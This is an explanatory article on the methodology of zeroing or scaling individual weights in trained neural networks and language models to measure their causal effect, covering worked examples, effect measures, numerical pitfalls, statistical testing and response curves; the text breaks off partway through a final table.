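# Removing and Weakening Individual Weights in a Trained Neural Network to Measure Their Causal Effect

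## Connection weights and what it means to intervene on one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good enough, and nobody chooses what each weight does. Reading the weights directly explains very little. Researchers can learn more by setting a single weight to zero or scaling it down, running the network again on the same inputs, and comparing the outputs with those of the original model. They have run versions of this experiment since the late 1980s, partly to make networks smaller and partly to explain how they work. The results are easy to misread without some idea of what a weight does.

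### Units, layers and weights

A network consists of units, which many authors call neurons. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe a unit as a weighted sum followed by a simple function. The unit takes some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and applies a function f to the total:

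z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

a = f(z)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. In the textbook's worked example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5, and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the total is 0.87. If f is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the activation is 0.70. Another common choice for f is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise.

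Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The weights between two layers form a weight matrix, with one entry for each pair of units. The entry w linking unit k to unit j adds w times k's activation to the sum inside unit j on every input, and does nothing else. The weight is fixed after training, but k's activation changes from input to input, so the same weight can contribute a lot on one input and nothing on another.

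Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token's position a list of numbers. It then updates these lists through many attention layers, which move information between positions, and feedforward layers, which work on each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of the textbook, describe each list as a residual stream because every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. They credit this description to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the original transformer, the stream held 512 numbers per position and each feedforward layer had 2,048 hidden units, so the two matrices in a single feedforward layer held about two million weights. The layer applies the same matrices at every position, so changing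 one weight alters the calculation at every token of every text.

The literature also uses the term "attention weights" for the proportions in which an attention layer mixes information from earlier positions. The model computes these afresh for each text, so they are a kind of activation. Here, "weights" refers only to the stored connection weights.

The last matrix in a transformer turns the final list of numbers into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy and is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of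 20 is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both cross-entropy and perplexity.

### Changing one weight and holding the rest

A network small enough to check by hand shows what the experiment looks like. Jurafsky and Martin give one that computes "exclusive or": two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden ReLU units and a ReLU output:

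h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

The model has six weights. The four into the hidden units are all 1, and the two into the output are 1 and −2. The table gives the output of the original model and the output after three different removals.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original model | Weight x₁→h₁ set to 0 | Weight h₂→y set to 0 | Whole unit h₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
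| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the weight from h₂ to the output makes one of the four answers wrong. On the other three inputs h₂ is zero, so the weight has no effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives two ways in which parameters can go unused on a particular input. What they read from the activations may be zero, as here, or the ReLU unit they feed may stay off. The weight from x₁ to h₂ is an example of the second on the input (1, 0). It adds 1 to the sum inside h₂, but the sum only reaches 0, so the unit stays off with or without the weight. A test on a handful of inputs can therefore easily miss a weight that matters on others.

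Causal inference describes this kind of experiment with the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to separate intervening on a quantity from merely observing it. *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's word for the operation, "surgery", and describes an intervention that cuts a quantity off from its usual causes and changes nothing else in the system. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models*, a biology paper, formally defines do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations as they were. For a weight, do(w = 0) sets one entry of one matrix to zero, and every other weight and bias keeps its trained value. The later activations must be free to change, because the weight's effect travels through them.

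Pearl, in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, writes an average causal effect as the expected outcome under one setting minus the expected outcome under another. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, carry this over to network weights. If w₀ is the trained value, and Y is the output or some score computed from it, then

effect = Y(w = βw₀) − Y(w = w₀)

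with all other weights fixed. The number β is the kept fraction. At β = 0 the weight is gone (removal), and between 0 and 1 it is weaker than before (attenuation). Ahmad and colleagues compare weights to switches, which an engineer can flip off or turn down gradually, though one of their interventions may cover several weights at once, namely those that lead from one unit to a chosen group of units in the next layer.

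Observation alone can't provide the same information. Within a single trained network the weight never varies, so it can't be correlated with the output. Someone could train many networks and check whether those with a small value in that position perform worse, but the training run that left this weight small also shaped all the others, and any of them might cause the difference in performance. Intervening avoids this problem by changing only the one weight. The experimenter can also run the same sentence through the network with and without the change, while a medical trial can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

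### Why the size of a weight is a poor guide

The largest weights do not always matter most, so looking only at size can mislead, even though it takes much less computation than removing weights. In the textbook unit from earlier, the largest of the three weights has the smallest effect on the activation for the given input. That weight, 0.9, is multiplied by the smallest input, 0.1, so it contributes only 0.09 to the total, while the weight of 0.3 contributes 0.18. Removing the 0.9 lowers the activation from 0.705 to 0.686, and removing the 0.3 instead lowers it to 0.666.

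Mozer and Smolensky (1988) argued in *Skeletonization* that a unit with large outgoing weights may matter little to the network as a whole. The effects of those weights may cancel each other out. The units they feed may have only small outgoing weights of their own, or may be saturated, so close to the end of their range that more input hardly changes their activity. The unit's own activity may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it, although deleting the unit without adding that bias could still harm performance. Mozer and Smolensky therefore defined a unit's relevance as the network's error on the training set without the unit minus the error with it.

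Mozer and Smolensky's simplest test shows how poorly a weight's size can indicate its relevance. They trained a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output on patterns in which input A predicted the answer perfectly, B and C predicted it less and less well, and D was useless. Over 100 training runs, the average weight from A was 3.15 and the average weight from C was 0.83, about a quarter as large. The relevance of A was 5.36 and that of C was 0.06, about a ninetieth as large. The weights reflected correlations in the data, including those the network did not need once it had A. Although Mozer and Smolensky were measuring units, each input in this network has exactly one outgoing weight, so removing an input is the same as removing its weight, and their results amount to an early single-weight experiment.

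They remarked at the end of the paper that the same procedure could work on individual connections, and that Yann Le Cun had independently developed something similar. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the objective function (the loss that training minimises) caused by deleting the parameter, which means setting it to zero and freezing it there. They wanted to avoid assuming that "magnitude equals saliency". Their network classified handwritten digits and reused weights, so 2,578 parameters controlled about 100,000 connections. Deleting one parameter therefore cut many connections at once, much as zeroing one feedforward weight in a transformer affects every position in the text.

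Le Cun and colleagues defined a parameter's saliency by the effect of deleting it, but they wrote that deleting each parameter in turn and re-evaluating the network would be "prohibitively laborious". With roughly 9,300 training examples, they would have had to run the network on an example some 24 million times. They instead estimated saliency from second derivatives of the loss. Mozer and Smolensky had earlier also used a derivative in place of deletion. Computers have since become enormously faster, but networks have also grown. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, which they call small, has 67 million parameters.

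### Weights, activations and units

Much of the work on explaining neural networks changes activations rather than weights. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example, a network that has hidden activations of −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1) and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting the first activation to 1.34 while keeping the input the same raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". This is also an intervention in Pearl's sense, but on an activation. It replaces the value that all of the unit's incoming weights jointly produced, its effect spreads through all of the outgoing weights, and it applies only to that run. An intervention on a weight changes one connection for every input.

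Ablating a whole unit means holding its activation at zero on all inputs, which has the same result as removing all its outgoing weights. In the exclusive-or network, ablating h₁ makes the network fail on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas removing just the weight from x₁ to h₁ makes it fail only on (1, 0), because h₁ still receives x₂.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found something similar in a language model trained on Python code. They examined a unit that is active mainly on numerals and has only nine nonzero input weights. They removed each weight in turn and looked at where the predictions changed. Some of the weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. "Detects digits" is a fair label for the unit, but it leaves out these differences between the weights. The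 model is unusual because it was trained so that about 99% of its weights are exactly zero, and they found far fewer weights with such clear roles in ordinary networks.

The distinction also matters for interpreting activation patching, a popular method that replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input and checks whether the behaviour transfers too. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that a component can look decisive in such a test because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own parameters contribute little to the ability under study. They instead copy one component's parameters from a specialised model into its base model. This intervention is coarser than changing one weight, but it also aims to find where training stored the ability. Ahmad and colleagues remarked in 2023 that relatively little research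 tried to explain networks by manipulating their weights. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that the field had still made "little progress" on how parameters carry out their computations.

Intervening on a weight can show whether the network uses it and whether the network needs it. The network uses a weight if changing it alters the output on at least one input. It needs the weight if removing it breaks the behaviour or makes it clearly worse. A network can use a weight without needing it when other weights make the same contribution. If removing one weight changes little, the weight may be unused or replaceable, and telling which requires further interventions, such as removing several weights together.

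Finally, the sign of the effect shows whether the weight helps or harms. Ahmad and colleagues measure the score that the network gives to a class of images. They count the unit behind the removed connections as necessary for that class if removal lowers the score, and as noisy or distracting if removal raises it. With loss or perplexity the signs are reversed, because a rise means the model got worse.

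## How to change one weight and measure the effect

The experiment needs only a few lines of code:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout and any other randomness that only training needs.
2. Run the original model on the inputs and save its outputs, preferably the logits.
3. Save the trained value w₀ of the weight under test.
4. Overwrite that weight with βw₀.
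5. Run the altered model on the same inputs, in the same batches.
6. Compare the two sets of outputs, one input at a time.
7. Write w₀ back and check that the model gives the saved outputs again.

Restoring the weight after each test matters most in a loop over many weights. If the code fails to restore one weight, every later test measures the removal of two. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) used such a loop on a small network that classified handwritten digits. Every 50 training steps, Evci zeroed each of the 200 weights in the first layer, one at a time, and recorded the change in loss on 1,000 images.

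### Shared weights, rounding and generated text

Some networks use the same weight in several places, as Le Cun and colleagues' digit classifier did. Many language models use the same matrix to turn tokens into lists of numbers at the input and to compute logits at the output, so zeroing one entry changes both calculations. To test only one of these uses, an experimenter first has to give each its own copy of the matrix.

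Quantised models store each weight as a small integer, and a group of weights (often 128) shares a scale factor. A weight stored as 3 can't be halved exactly. If the software rounds 1.5 up to 2, it keeps 0.67 of the weight instead of the intended 0.5. If the software requantises the whole group after an edit, removing the largest weight can change the scale factor and so alter the other weights in the group. It is safer to convert the model to ordinary floating-point numbers before starting, and to treat the converted version as the original model.

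Rounding can also hide an effect in the outputs. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are rounded to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. A change smaller than one step therefore either disappears or appears as a whole step. At a median of 1.16% of positions, the two leading tokens had exactly the same logit. For the analyses that depended on small gaps between logits, Felicio recomputed the logits with a 32-bit output layer.

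The comparison is even harder when the model generates its own text. Once the altered model produces a different token, its input differs from then on, so later differences come from both the weight and the changed text. With random sampling, even two runs of the original model produce different text. Felicio avoids this with teacher forcing, which means feeding both models the same text and comparing their predictions at each position.

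Some studies measure the effect in the text the model writes. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed large parts of weight matrices in five small language models and looked in their answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but this choice of decoding rule affected the results. Damage to one type of feedforward matrix made a model repeat itself in loops, which vanished when they sampled at a moderate temperature and penalised repetition.

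### What to put in place of the weight

Zeroing a weight stops the target unit from responding to changes in the source unit and also removes the connection's average contribution. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the source unit's activation is 3 on one input and 5 on another. The connection adds 1.5 and 2.5 to the sum inside the target unit, so zeroing the weight lowers that sum by 1.5 and 2.5. Adding the average contribution, 2.0, to the target unit's bias leaves shifts of only +0.5 and −0.5.

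In general, if a(x) is the source activation on input x and ā is its average over the dataset, the shifts are

zeroing alone: −w·a(x)

zeroing, with w·ā added to the bias: −w·(a(x) − ā)

The mean squared shift falls from w²(ā² + Var(a)) to w²Var(a), or from 4.25 to 0.25 in the example. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) derived the same result for whole hidden units: the error remaining after the correction is the variance of the activation. They deleted the 20% of feedforward units with the lowest variance from an image classifier and moved those units' average contributions into the next layer's biases. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 81.73% to 80.87%.

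*Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration* (2021) applies a bias correction after zeroing individual weights, and *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) combines a bias correction with rescaling of the surviving activations. The correction restores the average input to the next unit, but averages computed after the next nonlinear function can still be wrong. In early tests on language models, *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) found that the correction did not work well for attention units, which feed an attention layer's output matrix. Many recent language models have no biases in their feedforward layers, so the experimenter has to add one to apply the correction.

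Whether to correct the bias depends on the question. Zeroing alone shows the effect of removing the connection, while zeroing with the correction shows whether the network depends on how the connection's contribution varies from input to input. A weight that supplies a large, nearly constant amount can look useless in the corrected test even if it looked vital in the uncorrected one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement value can matter so much. Replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried about the input, but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then respond as if the input were different, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant that gives the smallest loss. They tested this on GPT-2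 small, an early language model, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median attention head or feedforward block, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zeroing and 33.0% of the damage caused by inserting the average. Most of the apparent importance of these components under zeroing therefore came from spoofing.

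The equivalent of their method for a single weight would be to zero the weight and search for the bias correction that gives the lowest loss. The gap is probably smaller for a typical weight than for a whole attention head, because a weight contributes one term to a sum of hundreds or thousands.

Instead of setting a weight to zero, one can replace it with the average of the other weights. Roll and colleagues tried this as a check on their zeroing. The average over a whole matrix was so close to zero that the disturbance to the next-token predictions typically differed by only about 2% from the disturbance caused by zeroing. With column averages, the difference was about 55%.

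Other reference values answer questions about training. If w_ref is the reference, the intervention is

w = w_ref + β(w₀ − w_ref)

which reduces to βw₀ when w_ref is zero. Setting w_ref to the weight's value before training shows whether the change that training made to it matters. Suppose a weight started at 0.30 and ended at 0.31. Removing it may do serious damage, while resetting it will probably do almost none.

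In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer ran this test on whole layers. In a small digit classifier, they could reset any layer except the first to its initial values with little loss of accuracy. When they instead gave any layer fresh random values, accuracy fell to chance. Training had changed the later layers too little to matter, or in ways that had little effect on accuracy, but the rest of the network had adapted to those layers' particular initial values.

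Retraining the other weights after the intervention tests whether a network can learn without certain weights, rather than whether the already trained network depends on them. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze pruned weights either at zero or at their initial values and then retrained the others. Freezing them at zero usually worked better, and the experiments suggested this was because most of the pruned weights had already been moving towards zero during training.

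For a fine-tuned model, the natural reference value for a weight is its value before fine-tuning. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, call resetting weights to this value "reversion" and use it to test whether newly acquired behaviour depends on particular weight changes. Zeroing a weight can't isolate the effect of its change, because it also removes whatever the weight did before fine-tuning.

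### Why to multiply and not subtract

Changing a weight by the same fixed amount can have different effects in different parts of a network because ReLU units can be rescaled. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by c, and its outgoing weights by 1/c, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A useful measure of a weight's effect should have the same value for both versions of the network.

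Take a ReLU unit with one incoming weight of 2, one outgoing weight of 3, no bias and an input of 1. With c = 10, the weights become 20 and 0.3.

| Change to the incoming weight | Output with weights 2 and 3 | Output with weights 20 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 1 | 3 | 5.7 |

Multiplying a weight by β has the same effect whether or not the weight has been rescaled by c, because β(cw) = c(βw). The effect of subtracting δ depends on c, because cw − δ = c(w − δ/c), so subtracting δ from the rescaled weight is equivalent to subtracting δ/c from the original. Evci describes a sensitivity test that moves every weight towards zero by the same small amount, so its scores depend on c. Resetting a weight to its initial value also gives a result that depends on c, unless the experimenter rescales the stored initial value too.

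The property is exact for ReLU, but not for some smoother functions that language models use. It also holds in part of the gated feedforward layers that are common today. In these layers, one matrix's output enters only by multiplication, so we can use c to rescale that matrix and the one after it.

### Measures of the effect

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the altered model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In the table, z stands for logits, p for the original probabilities, and y for the correct token. A prime (′) marks values from the altered model. Logarithms are natural, so loss and KL divergence are measured in nats.

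| Measure | Formula for one input | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit gap between A and B | (z′(A) − z′(B)) − (z(A) − z(B)) | −0.47 |
| Loss change | log p(y) − log p′(y) | +0.18 if A is correct, −0.29 if B is |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ p(v) log(p(v)/p′(v)) over all tokens v | 0.023 |
| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute changes in probability | 0.10 |
| Accuracy change | (1 if the altered model's top token is correct, otherwise 0) minus the same for the original | 0 |
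| Flip | 1 if the top token changes, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the change in one token's logit, z′(v) − z(v). It can mislead because adding the same number to every logit changes this measure but not the probabilities. The difference between two logits is unaffected by such a shift. In classification, the usual choice is the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.

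Loss change depends on which answer is correct, so it shows whether the weight helped. KL divergence needs no correct answers, so it measures how much the predictions changed but not whether they got better or worse. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise. For that reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the KL divergence from the untouched model, over a fixed pool of texts, to measure how far a change to the weights has moved the model. KL divergence is the average loss change that would result if the correct tokens followed the original model's own probabilities: 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.29 is 0.023, up to rounding.

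The measures also grow at different rates. Felicio points out that for small changes, a logit gap moves in proportion to the disturbance, while KL divergence grows with its square. Halving every logit shift cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, which makes weak effects look weaker. Total variation, like the logit gap, grows in proportion to the disturbance. In 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 language models, Felicio found that the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

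KL divergence is also easy to compute wrongly. The usual formula adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so when the two models are almost identical, the result is mostly rounding error. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed connections between components of GPT-2 models one at a time and scored each removal by KL divergence. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, between 19% and 59% of the scores had the wrong sign or were off by more than 10%, depending on the model and task. These errors were concentrated in scores below about 10⁻⁶, so the ranking of the largest effects hardly changed. In 16-bit arithmetic, that ranking also became unreliable, and in the larger model only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections belonged in the top 1,000.

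Each of those connections carries the output of a whole component, so a typical single weight probably has a smaller effect and a less reliable score. Replacing negative values with zero, the standard advice, hides only the visible errors. Greater precision doesn't help either if the software has already rounded the probabilities. Yang and colleagues instead work from the logits and rewrite the sum so that no term can be negative:

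KL = Σ p′(v) · (r·eʳ − eʳ + 1), where r = log p(v) − log p′(v)

They compute r from differences between the logits, and use a series for very small values. None of the 32-bit scores for the same GPT-2 connections was wrong with this method.

They also compared a language model with itself, running it once over a whole text and once token by token with stored intermediate results. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 10⁻¹⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻³ in bfloat16. Anyone who runs the original model one way and the altered model the other will count this difference as an effect of the weight. Their result suggests a simple check, which is to overwrite the weight with its own value and repeat the whole procedure to see how large this artefact is.

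### Averages and accuracy can hide an effect

In the bias example, the remaining shifts of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, even though the target unit's input changed both times. Loss changes can cancel in the same way if a weight lowers the loss on some texts and raises it on others. Averaging the absolute changes prevents this cancellation. Evci uses absolute values for this reason when measuring how much the loss changes after a unit's output is replaced with its average.

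Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, which matters when removing a weight lowers the loss, as it did in about 35% of Evci's first-layer removals. It also turns rounding errors of both signs into a positive average, so a weight with no effect can seem to have a small one. It makes sense to report the signed and absolute averages together.

A few inputs can also dominate an average. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an experiment that zeroed the same internal source in a language model on twelve prompts. Two of the prompts accounted for 98.2% of the total KL divergence. The paper also divides the divergence into two parts, branch and continuation. The branch part made up 0.3% of the total over all twelve prompts, but 87.7% of the divergence on the median prompt. The total alone therefore gives a false idea of a typical prompt. Plotting the effect for every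 input, or at least giving the median and the largest values, avoids this.

Accuracy misses more changes than the other measures because it registers a change only when the model's top answer changes. In the three-token example, the model's preference for A over B fell from 2:1 to 5:4, but accuracy stayed the same. Even when top answers do change, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones and leave accuracy unchanged, whereas the flip rate counts both.

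Liao and colleagues found damage of this kind in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning on financial charts had raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. They then restored the attention value and output matrices in the last six layers to their earlier values. The correct-class margin fell, as it did in all four of their other settings, but accuracy stayed at 98.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the damage.

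### Uncertainty, and testing many weights

For a given model and a given set of inputs, the effect is a plain calculation, with no uncertainty apart from rounding. Statistics come in when a researcher wants to say something about inputs outside the set. Let dᵢ be the effect on input i, d̄ the average over n inputs and s the standard deviation. If the inputs are independent and n is large, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

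d̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n

Using the differences dᵢ instead of two separate averages makes the interval much narrower. Some texts are far harder to predict than others, but each text is equally hard before and after the intervention, so subtracting largely cancels out that difficulty.

When the effects are very uneven, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw n inputs at random from the set, allowing repeats, compute the average effect, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Liao and colleagues used 2,000 such draws, with the same examples for every version of the model. Their intervals cover uncertainty about the images but not about the effect of retraining the model. No method gives a reliable interval from a sample of twelve prompts if two of them account for nearly all of the effect.

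The result can depend on what counts as one observation. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so treating each as a separate observation makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole documents is better. Roll and colleagues compared damage to attention matrices with damage to feedforward matrices and found different patterns of symptoms. The p-value was 0.0004 when the observations were 360 combinations of model, layer and severity, 0.09 when they were the five models, and 0.33 when they were the three model families. The larger p-values don't refute the finding, since a test on three observations could hardly have reached significance whatever the data, but they do mean that it may not hold for other model families.

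A small p-value also does not mean a large effect. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This multiplies perplexity by 1.001, a change hardly anyone would care about. With 10,000 independent inputs, the average is one standard error from zero and is not significant. With a million inputs, the same average is ten standard errors from zero, and the p-value is tiny. Almost any weight that receives a nonzero activation on some input changes the output a little, so the hypothesis of exactly no effect is usually false. A z-test at the 0.05 level, like the one Ahmad and colleagues use, is more informative if the researcher also sets a minimum effect in advance, for example by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.01 nats.

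Roll and colleagues examined effect size more directly by trying to tell from a single damaged model's symptoms whether the damage was in its attention or feedforward weights. On models left out of the fitting, they were right 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of damage differed clearly on average, but the difference was almost no help in identifying the damage in a single model.

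Testing every weight in a feedforward layer with two million weights would produce about 100,000 false positives at the 0.05 level, even if none of them had any effect. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 0.05 by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ here. Holm's method sets the same limit but is slightly less strict. It sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

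For a search through a whole layer, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often more suitable because it limits the expected share of false positives among the weights it selects. For m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, then selects the k weights with the smallest p-values. The correction can matter even with few tests. Roll and colleagues compared 21 symptoms and found that going off topic was 1.36 percentage points more common after feedforward damage, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 2.69. Although the interval excludes zero, the difference was not significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment.

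Choosing weights by their measured effect also inflates the estimates. The weight with the largest measured effect out of two million probably ranks first partly because of the particular inputs used. Measuring its effect again on new inputs gives a less biased estimate.

### Controls

A loss increase of 0.02 nats is hard to interpret without knowing what removing other weights does. The simplest control is to remove random weights from the same matrix. If k of N random weights have an effect at least as large as the tested weight's, then (k + 1)/(N + 1) is a p-value for testing whether the tested weight is unusual. With ten controls, the p-value can't go below 0.09, so a claim about a single weight needs at least a few dozen controls.

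Most weights in a trained network are small, so a randomly chosen weight is often an unfair control for a large one. Controls of equal size test whether anything besides size matters. Because of the rescaling described earlier, sizes are most comparable among weights that feed the same target unit, though their source activations can still differ. A better control matches the weight's contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the typical size or spread of its source activation. If the chosen weight still has a much larger effect than its matched controls, the reason is probably which source unit it connects to the target, or which inputs activate that source.

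Experiments on groups of weights need random control groups of the same size. Liao and colleagues kept only the fine-tuning changes to their chosen attention weights, reverted all the others, and compared the result with ten random selections that had the same number of weights in each layer. The chosen weights recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of the ten random selections in each of five settings. Evci also used a random control and found that removing the ten weights with the best individual scores sometimes raised the loss more than removing ten random weights, even though removing any one of the ten best-scoring weights alone would have lowered it.

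Different kinds of damage are easier to compare when they disturb the model by the same overall amount. Roll and colleagues paired feedforward damage with attention damage in the same layer of the same model, matching them so that both caused almost the same KL divergence from the intact model. The two kinds of damage in each pair still produced widely different symptoms, so the amount of disturbance did not explain the difference, at least in the two models where they made the comparison.

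## How the output responds as a weight is scaled down to zero

Removing a weight compares the network's output at β = 1 and β = 0. Measuring the output at values of β in between gives a response curve. Removal gives the point on this curve at β = 0, and slight attenuation gives the short stretch near β = 1. The two tests can give very different results, even in a network with two hidden units. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly treats ablation as a dose that can vary, but applies it to directions in weight space rather than single weights.

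### A curve with a threshold

Take a network with the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(βx₁ − x₂) = ReLU(2β − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁) = 2

y = 3h₁ + h₂

The weight under test links x₁ to h₁. Its trained value is 1, so its scaled value is β. In the original model, h₁ is 1 and y is 5. At β = 0.9, h₁ falls to 0.8 and y to 4.4. At β = 0.5, the two contributions to h₁ cancel, so h₁ is zero and y is 2. The unit stays off as β falls further, so y remains 2 down to β = 0.

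Halving the weight therefore lowers y by 3, as much as removing it does. The slope of the curve is 6 above β = 0.5 and zero below it, so extrapolating from the slope at β = 1 would wrongly predict that removal lowers y by 6. Testing removal alone would give the right drop, but it would not show that the weight affects y only above half its original strength.

The position of the kink depends on the input. If x₂ is 0.5, the unit switches off at β = 0.25, and if x₂ is 1.5, it switches off at β = 0.75. An average over many inputs has many small kinks, so it can look smooth even though each input's curve is a bent line.

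### Why ReLU networks give straight pieces

The output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths. Each path from an input to the output contributes the input multiplied by every weight along the way, and a path through a unit that is off contributes nothing. (Biases start paths of their own.) Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, prove that while the same units stay on, no weight appears in any term with an exponent above 1. This holds because each layer has its own weights and a path crosses each layer once. With every other weight held fixed, each logit is therefore

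z(β) = A + Bβ

where Bβ collects the paths that run through the weight under test and A collects the rest. In the example, the path from x₁ through h₁ contributes 2 · β · 3 = 6β, the path from x₂ through h₁ contributes −3, and the path through h₂ contributes 2. So y = 6β − 1 while both units are on. Once h₁ switches off, only the path through h₂ is left, and y = 2.

A and B change only when a unit switches on or off. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on/off patterns. Each pattern covers at most one unbroken range of β, because the sums inside the units are also linear in β while the pattern holds. The response curve of a logit on a single input therefore consists of finitely many straight pieces, and it has no jumps because ReLU is continuous.

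The number of kinks in the curve depends on the weight's layer. A weight that feeds the output directly gives a straight line. A weight into the last hidden layer affects only one hidden unit, so its curve has at most one kink and never reverses direction. Scaling a weight in an earlier layer can switch many later units on and off, so its curve can rise and fall several times.

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, prove a corresponding result for leaky ReLU units, which let through a small fraction of any negative sum. Their proof also covers convolutional layers, which reuse each weight at many places in an image. The pieces stay straight despite this reuse because a path still crosses the layer only once. The proof also includes the loss if it is the hinge loss, which is itself piecewise linear.

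### What bends the pieces

A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step, so a path can cross one weight many times. Suppose a unit feeds back into itself through a single weight and stays on for ten steps. Scaling that weight by β multiplies the contribution of the unit's starting activation by β¹⁰, which leaves 35% of it at β = 0.9. The pieces of the curve are then polynomials in β. A weaker form of this effect can occur in a language model that uses one matrix for both its input and its output, because a path can cross the same entry twice.

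Normalisation layers, which language models use throughout, bend the curve in another way. A common type divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, so changing one number changes all the others. Suppose the list is (3β, 4), where the weight affects only the first number. Normalisation turns it into (0.85, 1.13) at β = 1, (0.50, 1.32) at β = 0.5 and (0, 1.41) at β = 0. As β falls from 1 to 0, the second number grows by a quarter, and about two-thirds of that growth happens by β = 0.5. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, is an exception because in evaluation mode it divides by stored constants, which leaves the pieces of the curve straight.

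Attention layers and smooth activation functions also make the response curve bend. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has both, as well as root-mean-square normalisation and a shared token matrix, so its response curves may not be exactly straight anywhere.

The final softmax comes after the logits, so it changes the shape of the probability and loss curves but not the logit curves. Suppose y in the worked example is the logit of the correct token, and the only other token has a constant logit of 3.

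| β | y | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
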